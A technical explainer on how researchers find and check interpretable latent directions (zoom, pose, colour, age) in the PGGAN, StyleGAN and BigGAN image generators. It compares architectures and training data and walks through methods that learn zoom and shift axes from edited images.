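# Finding and checking interpretable axes in the latent spaces of PGGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN

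## What a latent axis is

A latent axis is a direction in the input of an image generator that changes one recognisable thing about the picture. The input is a list of random numbers, usually between 120 and 512 of them. Adding a suitable vector to that list can bring a dog closer, turn a face to the left, or change day to night. Researchers reported many such axes in PGGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN, mostly between 2019 and 2021, and often chose the names themselves after looking at the results. After finding an axis, researchers still need to show that its name is accurate, and the evidence they need depends on what the name means.

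### The generator and its input

All three generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, receives an image x, which may be a real photograph or a product of G, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, and wrote the contest as

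min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over random inputs. Updates to D increase the sum by raising D's output for real images and lowering it for generated ones. Updates to G decrease the sum and can affect only the second average. The paper proves that, with unlimited capacity, the problem has a single solution, in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D outputs ½ for every image. Actual training alternates small updates to the two networks and stops before reaching this solution.

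This objective does not specify what any individual number in z should control. According to the short history in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025), this is why researchers looked for meaningful directions after training instead of building them in.

This work uses only the trained generator, not the discriminator. The list z is the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space, Z. Each number in z normally comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the resulting distribution of codes is the same in every direction, so it gives no hint of where a useful direction might lie. Any special directions come from the generator. BigGAN also takes a class label, such as "goldfinch", which stays fixed during an edit. StyleGAN converts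 z into a second code, w, which researchers can change instead of z.

### Moving a code along a direction

The edit itself is one addition. Take a code z and its image G(z), choose a direction n and a step size α, and generate

G(z + αn)

A negative α moves the code in the opposite direction. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) gave n a length of one. The position of a random code along n, nᵀz, then follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and adding αn raises that position by exactly α without moving the code in any perpendicular direction. A step of 3 therefore moves a code from the middle of the distribution to three standard deviations out. For codes of 512 numbers, Shen and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in a million lies more than 5 units from the middle along any given direction, so a very large α gives the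 generator inputs that it almost never received in training.

The idea that one vector might represent a meaning came from language research. In a well-known result on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was closest to "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on the codes of DCGAN, an early GAN trained on about 350,000 cropped faces. Each code had 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution, whereas later generators used a Gaussian. For example, one could take the code for a smiling woman, subtract the code for a woman with a neutral face, and add the code for a man with a neutral face. From the result, the generator should produce a picture of a smiling man.

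Radford and colleagues got unstable results with one example face per term, but when they averaged the codes of three faces for each term, the pictures consistently matched the sum. Averaging plausibly helps because each face's hair, lighting and background also affect the subtraction, and these differences partly cancel across several faces. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave a noisy overlay of misaligned faces.

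They also built what would now be called an axis. They averaged four samples of faces looking left and looking right, took the vector from one average to the other, and added portions of it to random new codes, which made the new faces turn. This went further than the smooth transitions between handwritten digits that Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown. A path between two codes always ends at the second image, whatever the latent space is like, and doesn't show how a third image would change. The "turn" vector worked on faces that had not been used to make it, but the evidence was a page of pictures, with no count of how often the vector failed.

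### What "interpretable" claims

Calling a direction interpretable implies that it has the same effect whatever the starting image, that it changes only one property, and that people who see the change agree on what to call it. Papers seldom test all three conditions, and a direction can meet one but not another.

Two of the claims fit into symbols. Let f be a score for some property, for example a classifier's output for "smiling". In the idealised model of Shen and colleagues, the score changes in proportion to the step:

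f(G(z + αn)) = f(G(z)) + λα

where λ is a constant. The gain, λα, does not contain z, and that is the claim of the same effect on every image. The claim of a single property says that for every other score, the value before the edit equals the value after it. A researcher can check this only for properties that have a score, so a direction that passes may still alter something that nobody measured. The claim about names has no such equation, because it concerns the viewers as much as the images.

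A latent direction can have different effects on different classes of image. *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) describes a BigGAN direction that turns red sports cars blue but leaves fire engines red. Someone who looked only at sports cars would call it a colour axis. Across 200 images per class, a measure of perceptual distance between the images before and after the edit also differed between the two classes. Jahanian and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training photographs, in which sports cars vary in colour far more than fire engines do.

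Having the same effect everywhere in the latent space is not enough to make a direction useful. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) shows a direction that turns every starting image into almost the same final image, without controlling any attribute people would want to name.

A direction that changes more than one property is usually called entangled. In the face generator PGGAN, for example, Shen and colleagues found a direction that makes people look older. Viewers would easily name it as age, but it also tends to make the people in the images male. This partly reflects the training photographs, in which age, gender and eyeglasses are correlated.

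A direction can change the pixels consistently and still get a name that fits only some of the images. Härkönen and colleagues note that a direction that makes BigGAN's images bluer may correspond to winter for one class of scene and nighttime for another. "Bluer" would be a fair name for it, but a researcher who happened to try it on the first class might well call it "winter".

It matters who names a direction. The interface that Härkönen and colleagues built lets the user type in a name for each direction, but does not test whether the names fit. Voynov and Babenko's assessors judged whether a direction worked consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. They did not have to name the factor, so two assessors could approve the same direction with different words in mind. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021)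 did test names on strangers, and some failed badly. When asked which of four altered kitchens showed a change of "angle", crowdworkers chose correctly 13% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They may have understood "angle" differently from the people whose descriptions supplied the word, or the direction may not have changed the angle in those kitchens.

### The kinds of change that researchers report

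Most of the reported axes fall into four families. The table gives typical members of each and the generators in which researchers found them.

| Family | Typical changes | Generator and source |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Zoom, sideways and vertical position, rotation | BigGAN (Jahanian and colleagues) |
| Geometry | Head pose | PGGAN (Shen and colleagues) |
| Colour and light | Red, green and blue levels, brightness | BigGAN and StyleGAN (Jahanian and colleagues) |
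| Texture and background | Sharpness, added grass, background blur, background removal | BigGAN (Voynov and Babenko) |
| Attributes of one domain | Smile, age, gender, eyeglasses | PGGAN (Shen and colleagues) |
| Attributes of one domain | Hair colour, wrinkles, how "sporty" a car looks | StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor (Härkönen and colleagues) |

The family an axis belongs to largely determines how one can search for it. Ordinary image software can enlarge, shift or recolour any picture, so it can supply automatic targets for geometry and colour. For example, it can double the size of an image, and the search then looks for the vector that leads from the original to the enlarged version. No such simple operation adds a smile, so a researcher needs labelled faces, a classifier, or a method that proposes directions without a target and leaves a person to recognise the smile among them. A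 search without a target found background removal in BigGAN, and Voynov and Babenko argue that it would have been hard to find otherwise.

The four families overlap. Head pose is geometry, but Shen and colleagues found it with labels, as they did smiles and glasses. Raising the brightness in BigGAN can turn an erupting volcano into a dormant one, which changes more than the light. The scheme also has no obvious place for objects that appear or disappear. When Schwettmann and colleagues let crowdworkers describe changes in BigGAN scenes in their own words, 32% of the frequent terms named objects such as trees and cabinets, 48% named attributes such as "warmer", and only 20% concerned geometry. The four families cover what researchers have looked for and reported, rather than everything the generators can do.

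### Why trained GANs suited the search

A trained GAN is well suited to this work. It takes one short vector as input, plus a class label in BigGAN's case, and the vector's distribution is known exactly. Researchers can therefore sample as many codes as they like, generate an image from each in a single forward pass, and store it with its code. Shen and colleagues made 500,000 such pairs. The generator is deterministic when its other inputs are held fixed, so any difference between G(z) and G(z + αn) comes from the change in z. Because the output is an image, a person can see at a glance whether, for example, a face has turned.

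Limited computing power was another reason to search finished generators for directions. Härkönen and colleagues observed that training a model like BigGAN took more computing power than nearly any researcher had. Many people who could never have trained a generator with tidier controls were able to search an existing one.

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, lists the properties that people came to expect of a latent space because GANs had them. Any code gives a sensible image, nearby codes give similar images, codes in between give mixtures, and changing the code changes the image noticeably. Diffusion models, which have displaced GANs as the leading image generators since about 2020, lack some of these properties. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and their internal state is different at every step. In Schaerf's tests, the starting noise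 affected only the composition of the image, and small moves soon led to a completely different one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, likewise say that diffusion models give better images but lack the clearly defined semantic axes that people can find in GANs.

Recent work on controllable images has moved from GANs to diffusion models, and image quality is not the only reason. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) required a generator with independent, nameable controls. It uses SliderSpace, a method that extracts named axes from diffusion models, instead of the StyleGAN and GANSpace directions used in earlier experiments of this type, partly because many of those directions remain entangled. Naming axes is still difficult in diffusion models. According to *SCALEX* (2025), methods that search these models for directions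 without labels still depend on a person to look at the images and decide what each direction means.

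## Choosing a generator: PGGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN

PGGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN differ mainly in where the latent code enters the network. PGGAN feeds it only to the first layer. StyleGAN converts it into a second code that goes to every layer. BigGAN feeds it, together with a class label, to the first layer and to later ones. These differences determine which spaces a researcher can search and whether an edit can be limited to some layers. The training photographs matter at least as much, because a generator trained only on centred faces is unlikely to have learned how to move a face sideways.

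### PGGAN

PGGAN, short for "progressive growing GAN", was introduced by Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Training starts with images of 4×4 pixels, then adds layers that repeatedly double the resolution, up to 1024×1024. The network grows only during training. Once trained, it sends a code through all its layers in a single pass.

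The first layer turns the code's 512 numbers into 512 feature maps. Each map is a 4×4 grid showing how strongly some feature is present in each part of the picture. Later layers combine each cell with its neighbours, and the network doubles the width and height of the grids eight times. A final layer converts the maps into red, green and blue values.

The whole code enters at the first layer, so a change to z affects everything that follows. A researcher can't, for example, apply a direction only to the layers that handle colour. The same 512 numbers also determine incidental details such as the placement of individual hairs, so a step that turns the head may also rearrange the hair.

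Karras and colleagues trained PGGAN on codes drawn from the surface of a sphere, so all the codes had the same length. An edited code z + αn usually lies slightly off that surface. This hardly matters for ordinary steps, because a Gaussian code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6, and a perpendicular step of 3 lengthens it to only about 22.8.

### StyleGAN and its second latent space

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) redesigns PGGAN's generator. An eight-layer mapping network first turns the code z, again 512 numbers, into another 512 numbers, w, in a space called W. Every image starts from the same learned 4×4 grid, and w shapes the image only by adjusting the 18 layers that follow, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024.

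At each layer, a learned linear formula turns w into a "style", which consists of a scale y_s and a shift y_b for every feature map. An operation called adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) then changes feature map x_i to

AdaIN(x_i, y) = y_s,i · (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map. The normalisation removes the map's previous overall strength, and the style sets a new one. Each style therefore controls one convolution before the next style overrides it, which keeps the styles' effects fairly separate.

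The designers demonstrated this by giving some layers the w of face A and the rest the w of face B. When the 4×4 and 8×8 layers received B's w, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses, but A's colours. The 16×16 and 32×32 layers passed on smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Layers from 64×64 upwards mainly passed on the colour scheme and fine texture.

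StyleGAN learned to tolerate such mixtures because 90% of the images it generated during training used two codes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. Mixing two codes raised StyleGAN's FID from 4.40 to 5.11, but raised it from 4.42 to 8.22 in a version trained without mixing.

Allowing each layer its own w gives a larger space, which *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) calls W+. With 18 layers, W+ has 9,216 dimensions. A layer-wise edit is a move in W+ that changes the copies of w at only some layers.

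StyleGAN also adds random noise after each convolution. The noise determines details such as the exact position of hairs and freckles, and leaves pose and identity unchanged. Researchers should keep it fixed when they compare images before and after an edit, or some of the differences will come from the noise.

The argument for using W instead of Z is based on gaps in the training data. Suppose the photographs include no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a fixed Gaussian distribution, and the generator should reproduce the proportions in the photographs, so almost no part of Z should produce a long-haired man. The mapping from codes to images must curve to exclude this combination, and a straight line that lengthens hair may then also change gender. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can account for much of this curvature, leaving straighter directions in W.

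To test this, Karras and colleagues used 40 facial attributes. For each one they generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with a classifier and kept the half with the most confident labels. They then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of faces with and without the attribute. A score of 1 would mean that the boundaries predicted every label with certainty, and higher scores mean more uncertainty about the labels. An improved PGGAN scored 10.78 in Z, while the final StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. Adding a mapping network in front of the PGGAN-style generator gave a score of 6.52 in W but raised the Z score to 170.29.

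These scores show that a flat boundary separates the labelled attributes better in W. They don't show that crossing a boundary changes only one attribute, and they cover only faces. Jahanian and colleagues provide some outside support, having got drastic colour changes in StyleGAN's W after training a direction on as few as 2,000 codes, whereas 60,000 codes in PGGAN's latent space gave a weaker effect. In PGGAN, changing the zoom also changed the lighting.

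W still contains many entangled directions. The average of all w codes gives a sort of average face. Moving from a particular face through this average to the opposite side produces what the StyleGAN paper calls an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, eyeglasses, age, colouring and hair length often flip.

Working in W also has drawbacks. W has no fixed distribution, so a step of 3 doesn't correspond to three standard deviations as it does in Z. A straight line between two valid codes may also cross regions that the mapping network never outputs, where the generator may make poor images. StyleGAN's designers found a sign of this using perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes for a tiny step. It averaged 234.0 along lines between codes and 195.9 at the ends of those lines.

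Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They traced blob-like marks in StyleGAN's images to AdaIN and removed them by replacing AdaIN with an operation that rescales the weights of each convolution. Every layer still has its own style, so layer-wise edits still work. They also stopped growing the network during training, because teeth and eyes in the earlier generators could stay in one place and then jump when they should have moved smoothly. This is a problem for an axis that turns the head.

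StyleGAN2 also has a training penalty that bears directly on edits:

E[(‖J_wᵀy‖ − a)²]

Here J_w describes how each pixel responds to small changes in w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the lengths ‖J_wᵀy‖. The penalty encourages steps of equal size in W to change the image by equal amounts, whatever the starting point and direction, but it doesn't require a direction to change only one property. Together, all the modifications reduced path length from 212.1 to 145.0 for faces and from 1,484.5 to 415.5 for cars, and reduced the FID for faces from 4.40 to 2.84. Härkönen and colleagues used StyleGAN2 for faces, cars, cats, churches and horses.

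### BigGAN and skip-z

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network generates images of every class. The user chooses a class, and the network represents it by a learned list of 128 numbers, the class embedding.

The original BigGAN splits z into chunks of 20 numbers. The first chunk and the class embedding together produce the initial 4×4 grid. Each later chunk goes to one residual block, a group of layers that usually doubles the resolution. The chunk and the class embedding set a gain and a bias for each feature map in the block, much as a style does in StyleGAN. The version for 128×128 images has five blocks, so z has 6 × 20 = 120 numbers. Larger versions have more blocks, so z has 140 numbers at 256×256 and 160 at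 512×512.

Brock and colleagues call these extra connections "skip-z". They added them to let the code directly influence features at several resolutions, not to support editing. The change improved performance by around 4% and training speed by 18%.

BigGAN-deep, a version four times as deep, feeds the whole latent code to the first layer and to every block instead of splitting it into chunks. The code has 128 numbers at every image size, and the 512×512 model has 14 blocks. BigGAN-deep makes better images, with an FID of 5.7 at 128×128 compared with 8.7 for the original.

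The original BigGAN allows layer-wise edits without any modification. A change to one number in the third chunk of z, for example, enters at a single block and affects only that block and later ones. In *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) took advantage of this by searching only the first chunk for zoom and shift, because the 4×4 grid it helps produce already has a left, right, top and bottom. In BigGAN-deep, every number in z reaches every block, so a layer-wise edit requires separate copies of z for different blocks, which Härkönen and colleagues supplied.

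The chunks also complicate a common comparison, in which researchers use single coordinates of z and random vectors as baselines for the directions they found. The Gaussian distribution of z is the same along both kinds of direction, but their effects on the original BigGAN differ. A single coordinate enters the network at one point, whereas a random vector changes all six inputs of the 128×128 version. A coordinate may therefore look cleaner than a random vector simply because it changes only one input. BigGAN-deep doesn't have this particular difference.

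Readers therefore need to check which version a study used:

- Voynov and Babenko used the 128×128 model with a 120-number code, which matches the original design.
- Härkönen and colleagues used BigGAN-deep at 512×512.
- Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used both, with measurements of zoom and shift on the 128×128 BigGAN and a comparison of computing times on BigGAN-deep.
- Jahanian and colleagues call their generator BigGAN and do not name the version.

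A vector from one version cannot be used in another, and differences between the studies' results may come partly from the generators.

BigGAN's main advantage is that one direction can be tried on many classes, such as goldfinches, volcanoes and sports cars. Jahanian and colleagues trained each of their vectors across all the categories, and Härkönen and colleagues found that their component 6 controlled zoom in every class they tested. Brock and colleagues had earlier found that when they kept z fixed and changed only the class, the new object often had the same pose, which hints that classes share some controls. However, in one of their examples, whether the image was black and white depended on the combination of z and class. This suggests that some properties depend on both, so an axis for such a property may work in one class and fail in another.

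PGGAN and StyleGAN have no class input in these experiments. Karras and colleagues trained a separate PGGAN for each of 30 categories in LSUN, a large set of photographs of scenes and objects. There is no reason to expect a zoom direction found in the bedroom network to work in the church network, so each network needs its own search.

### How training photographs limit the axes

PGGAN's face generator learned from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits that Karras and colleagues cropped by a fixed rule. Let e be the midpoint between the eyes and m the midpoint of the mouth. The centre c and side length s of the square crop are

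c = e − 0.1(e − m)

s = max(4.0 × distance between the eyes, 3.6 × distance from e to m)

The crop also rotates to follow the eyes and mouth. When the first term sets the size, the eyes are always a quarter of the image's width apart, just above the centre. If the head turns sideways, the eyes appear closer together, and the second term can set the size instead, which stops the crop from shrinking too far. The rule removes most variation in position, size and tilt but keeps variation in the direction the head faces. The training also used mirror images, so there were as many heads turned left as right.

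StyleGAN's face generator was trained mostly on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits that its designers aligned and cropped automatically. In StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, Härkönen and colleagues found that the only geometric changes along the main directions of variation were rotations, all within the first three components. They found no sideways or vertical movement and attributed this to the alignment.

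That search did not specifically target movement, so it might have missed a weak movement axis. Jahanian and colleagues did try to shift faces horizontally and vertically in PGGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, with little effect. Together, the two results are good evidence that aligned face generators offer almost no control over position. A generator trained on a different dataset would be a better choice for moving a face across the frame.

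The limit comes more from the photographs than from StyleGAN's design. In the StyleGAN trained on LSUN bedrooms, which don't have this alignment, the coarsest styles control the camera's viewpoint, the middle styles determine the furniture, and the finest styles affect colours and materials. When Härkönen and colleagues varied the first eight principal coordinates in a StyleGAN2 trained on cats and kept the other 504 fixed, the camera angle and the cat's orientation changed, while the colours stayed roughly the same.

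More varied photographs are harder to imitate. Karras and colleagues called cats a difficult dataset because the images vary in pose, zoom level and background. StyleGAN's FID was 8.53 for cats and 2.65 for bedrooms, although scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

Brock and colleagues cropped each ImageNet photograph along its longer side and resized it, without aligning the objects. Laptops, for example, appear at many different sizes. BigGAN could therefore learn to vary zoom and position, although many objects are still near the centre. The variety within a class also affects how far an edit can go.

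Gaps in the training data can also cause a direction to have little or no effect on some images while working on others. In StyleGAN2, a direction that adds wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face, and directions for makeup and lipstick did little to male faces. Härkönen and colleagues also failed to produce a "masculine child" by combining two edits that worked separately.

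A generator can sometimes produce things its training photographs never showed. Jahanian and colleagues made green faces with StyleGAN by moving along a colour direction, and the faces otherwise changed little. In BigGAN, colour edits were more likely to change what the picture showed. A plausible reason for the difference is that StyleGAN's fine layers can rescale colour features across the whole image after earlier layers have set the shape of the face.

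### The designs compared

| | PGGAN | StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 | BigGAN | BigGAN-deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent size | 512 | 512 in Z and 512 in W | 120, 140 or 160, depending on resolution | 128 |
| Training data | CelebA-HQ faces, or one LSUN category per network | FFHQ or CelebA-HQ faces, or one LSUN category per network | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Resolution | 1024×1024 for faces, 256×256 for LSUN | 1024×1024 for faces, 256×256 for bedrooms and cats, 512×384 for cars | 128×128 to 512×512 | 128×128 to 512×512 |
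| Spaces to search | Z | Z, W and W+ | Z, as a whole or by chunk | Z |
| Places to edit | First layer only | Each of 18 layers at full resolution | First layer and each block, through its own chunk | All blocks together, unless the user supplies separate copies of z |
| One axis for many classes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical axes | Head pose, smile, age, gender, eyeglasses | Head rotation, hair colour, lighting, wrinkles, car style | Zoom, shift, background blur and removal | Zoom, foliage, cloudiness, time of day |

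For faces, StyleGAN2 is the best starting point because it has the W latent space, allows layers to be edited separately and produces better images. PGGAN is now useful mainly for repeating or checking earlier results. Studying zoom or position across many kinds of object requires BigGAN. The original version allows edits to single chunks of the latent vector, while BigGAN-deep produces better images.

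### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The starting noise of a diffusion model is a poor substitute for a GAN's latent code, so researchers now look for directions inside the network. In many diffusion models, noise is removed by a U-Net, which compresses the image into a small grid and then expands it again. The values at the narrowest point form the h-space. *ELROND* (2026) credits Kwon and colleagues (2022) with showing that these values have semantic structure.

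The network computes new h-space values at every step, so an edit has to change them while the image is forming rather than set them beforehand. A direction is much easier to use if the same vector works at every step. *SCALEX* reports that its h-space vectors are stable across steps and across different starting noise. It also describes h-space as linear, the property that made simple addition work in GANs. Other researchers have used h-space to edit attributes, discover concepts without labels and reduce bias in generated images. Diffusion models without a U-Net have no h-space in this sense.

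SCALEX derives its directions from text prompts, without training a classifier for each attribute, so each direction has a name from the start. The name still needs checking, because a direction derived from the word "elderly" could also add eyeglasses, as an age direction can in a GAN.

ELROND instead searches the numbers that represent a word in the prompt. It generates several images from the same prompt and uses backpropagation to trace the differences between them back to that word. It then looks for common patterns in the results, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few features from a large learned set. This avoids the need for pairs of contrasting prompts, which would require knowing the attribute in advance.

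Recent work on interpretable directions still uses GANs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, explains controllable generation through GANSpace, with StyleGAN and BigGAN as the two examples. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) takes interpretable directions from S-space, the space of StyleGAN's individual style values, and maps them to paths in a diffusion model's h-space. These paths follow the local geometry of h-space, so they can curve. The diffusion model produces the image, but the meaning of the edit comes from StyleGAN, so a direction misnamed in StyleGAN could be misnamed in the diffusion model too.

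## Finding zoom and position axes from image edits

An edited image can serve as the target in a search for a zoom or position axis, so the search needs no labels or measurements. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, argue that moving an image sideways is easier than locating the object in it.

Three groups used edits such as zooming and shifting to search for the matching latent directions, mainly in BigGAN. Jahanian and colleagues trained a vector directly against edited images. Plumerault and colleagues found the code of each edited image, then fitted a vector to those codes. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues applied the edit inside the network, to the output of its first layer, and calculated the vector with a formula.

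### Training a vector against edited images

Jahanian and colleagues looked for the vector w that minimises

E[L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))]

The average runs over random codes z and random amounts α. Here edit(G(z), α) is the image after ordinary software has zoomed or shifted it by α, and L measures how far the generator's output is from that target. Training sets both the length and the direction of w, so its length isn't fixed at one like that of n in earlier formulas, and α measures the amount of zoom or shift instead of standard deviations.

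Each round of training starts with a random code z and a random α. The program generates G(z) and edits it to make the target. It then generates a second image from z + αw and compares it with the target using an L2 loss, which is based on the squared differences between pixel values. Backpropagation computes how each number in w should change to reduce the loss, while the generator's weights stay fixed. Jahanian and colleagues repeated this over 20,000 codes, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They got similar results when they replaced L2 with LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference by comparing images through the features of a trained neural network.

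Some parts of an edited image have no target. For example, shifting a picture 30 pixels to the right leaves an empty strip of that width on the left. A mask removes this strip from the loss, so the generator can fill it with anything. Without the mask, training would favour vectors that draw a blank bar at the edge. When masked training was used, the generator added sky above a daisy that moved down the frame and grass below one that moved up.

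All the ImageNet classes share one vector, w, so a class whose best zoom direction differs slightly from w would get a weaker or less clean zoom.

Other edits need only a different target. Shifts moved images by up to half their width or height, with the distance rescaled to a number between −1 and 1. Rotations turned images by up to 45 degrees either way. Colour edits changed the red, green or blue channel by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the vectors for the three channels, one for each, were trained at the same time.

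### A twofold zoom in numbers

To zoom in on a 128×128-pixel image by a factor of two, the software crops the central 64×64 pixels and enlarges them to 128×128, so a dog 40 pixels wide becomes 80 pixels wide. The ratio of the crop's side to the original side, a, is 0.5 here. Jahanian and colleagues set the latent step to the natural logarithm of a, which is −0.693, so training pushes G(z − 0.693w) towards the enlarged picture.

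Zooming out by the same factor uses a = 2 and a step of +0.693. The software shrinks the picture to 64×64 pixels and centers it in the frame. Only that quarter of the frame has a target, and the mask covers the rest.

| Edit | a | Step, ln a | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom in 4× | 0.25 | −1.386 | z − 1.386w |
| Zoom in 2× | 0.5 | −0.693 | z − 0.693w |
| No change | 1 | 0 | z |
| Zoom out 2× | 2 | 0.693 | z + 0.693w |
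| Zoom out 4× | 4 | 1.386 | z + 1.386w |

The logarithm is necessary because zooms multiply while latent steps add. Zooming in by a factor of two takes a step of −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. Doing this twice enlarges the picture by a factor of four and takes a total step of −1.386, the logarithm of 0.25. The logarithm also gives zooming in and zooming out opposite signs, and it gives a step of zero when there is no zoom. If the step were a itself, an unedited image would need a step of 1, and training would push G(z + w) to look the same as G(z).

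The target image for a zoom-in is slightly blurry, because enlarging 64×64 pixels adds no detail. The generator can add detail, such as individual hairs, but it doesn't always zoom in as far as the target. With a Persian cat, the walk consistently zoomed in too little.

### Why one fixed vector

Jahanian and colleagues argue that letting the direction depend on the starting image gains nothing if α can take any value. A neural network F could compute a direction from each code z, giving G(z + αF(z)), but they argue that F would learn to output the same direction for every z.

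Their proof relies on the fact that making the same edit twice is equivalent to making one edit of double the size:

edit(G(z), 2α) = edit(edit(G(z), α), α)

Shifting by 5 pixels twice, for example, is the same as shifting by 10. In latent space, a single step of 2α leads from z to z + 2αF(z). Two steps of α lead first to z₁ = z + αF(z), and then to z₁ + αF(z₁). Both routes should end at the same place, so

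z + 2αF(z) = z + αF(z) + αF(z₁)

Subtracting z + αF(z) from both sides leaves αF(z) = αF(z₁), and therefore F(z) = F(z₁).

Jahanian and colleagues conclude more from this proof than it shows. The code z₁ lies on the straight path that starts at z, so the proof shows only that the direction can't change along that path. It doesn't compare codes on different paths, so a zoom could still need a longer step for one dog than for another. The proof also assumes that two codes that should give the same image must be the same code, which a generator doesn't guarantee. The proof is a good reason to expect straight paths, but using the same w for every image is still an assumption that needs testing. The proof doesn't apply to the non-linear walk that Jahanian and colleagues also tried, because that walk allows only steps of one fixed size.

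### Recovering the code of the edited image

Plumerault and colleagues first searched for a code z_T that makes the generator reproduce the edited image, and paired it with the original code z₀. After collecting many such pairs, they fitted a direction to them.

The search for z_T uses gradient descent on the code, and it can easily stall. For example, a generator might draw a white disc on a black background when the target disc is far to the right. If the two discs don't overlap, moving the generated disc slightly doesn't change the pixel error, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move it. Plumerault and colleagues therefore divided each edit into about ten small ones. For a shift of 30 pixels, the first target would be 3 pixels away, the next 6, and so on, with each search starting from the code that the previous one found. They made every target from the original image so that errors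 in the intermediate images didn't carry over into later targets.

An unrestricted search also tends to end at codes that the generator hardly ever received in training, which produce unrealistic images. When d is large, random codes of d numbers have a length close to √d, about 11 for this BigGAN. The search therefore considered only codes with ‖z‖ ≤ √d.

The usual squared error has another drawback, which is that it favours blurry images. Plumerault and colleagues explain this by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Suppose that one fine pattern has strength r in the target and r̂ in the generated image, and that the angles θ and θ̂ describe where its light and dark bands fall. Its contribution to the squared error is

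r̂² + r² − 2r̂r cos(θ̂ − θ)

A generator with a short code can't put every hair in the right place. If the position of the bands is effectively random, the cosine averages to zero and leaves r̂² + r². This is smallest when r̂ is zero, so the search removes the fine pattern altogether. The remedy is to blur the difference between the two images before squaring it:

L(I₁, I₂) = ‖(I₁ − I₂) * σ‖²

Here * σ means blurring with a Gaussian filter, typically with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Blurring reduces the weight of fine patterns, so the generator can produce plausible fur without matching every hair in the target. Plumerault and colleagues tested this loss by reconstructing one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average LPIPS distance was 0.52 with the blurred loss and 0.57 with the ordinary squared error. This improvement is small compared with the variation between images,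 which had a standard deviation of 0.12 for the blurred loss and 0.14 for the ordinary one.

As in the other method, the loss ignores regions without a target. Plumerault and colleagues also discarded the 10% of codes with the worst reconstructions, because the generator can't produce every edited image. For example, it may be unable to produce a dog at the very edge of the frame if no training photograph showed one there. Dropping these codes gives a cleaner direction, but the fit then relies on the images in which the edit worked best.

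### Fitting position to one projection

The second stage assumes that a single number determines the property t, such as horizontal position. That number is the projection of z on a unit vector u:

t = g(⟨z, u⟩), with ‖u‖ = 1

The function g is piecewise linear, and training fits g and u together. The object's position in the original image is unknown, so training uses the size of the edit, δt, which is how far the software moved the picture. It brings the difference g(⟨z_T, u⟩) − g(⟨z₀, u⟩) as close to δt as possible, with g(0) set to 0.

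The curve g converts a distance in latent space into a distance in the picture, and the two needn't be proportional. Plumerault and colleagues work out an example for dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes whose horizontal positions are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The projection ⟨z, u⟩ follows a Gaussian distribution. If the generator reproduces the even spread of positions, g has to be

g(s) = ½ erf(s/√2)

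where s is the projection and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve related to the Gaussian. Moving s from 0 to 1 shifts the shape by 0.34 of the range, but moving it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.14. When Plumerault and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, another kind of image generator, on dSprites, the measured positions did follow this S-shape. The control was more precise in autoencoders whose training had encouraged separate factors in the code.

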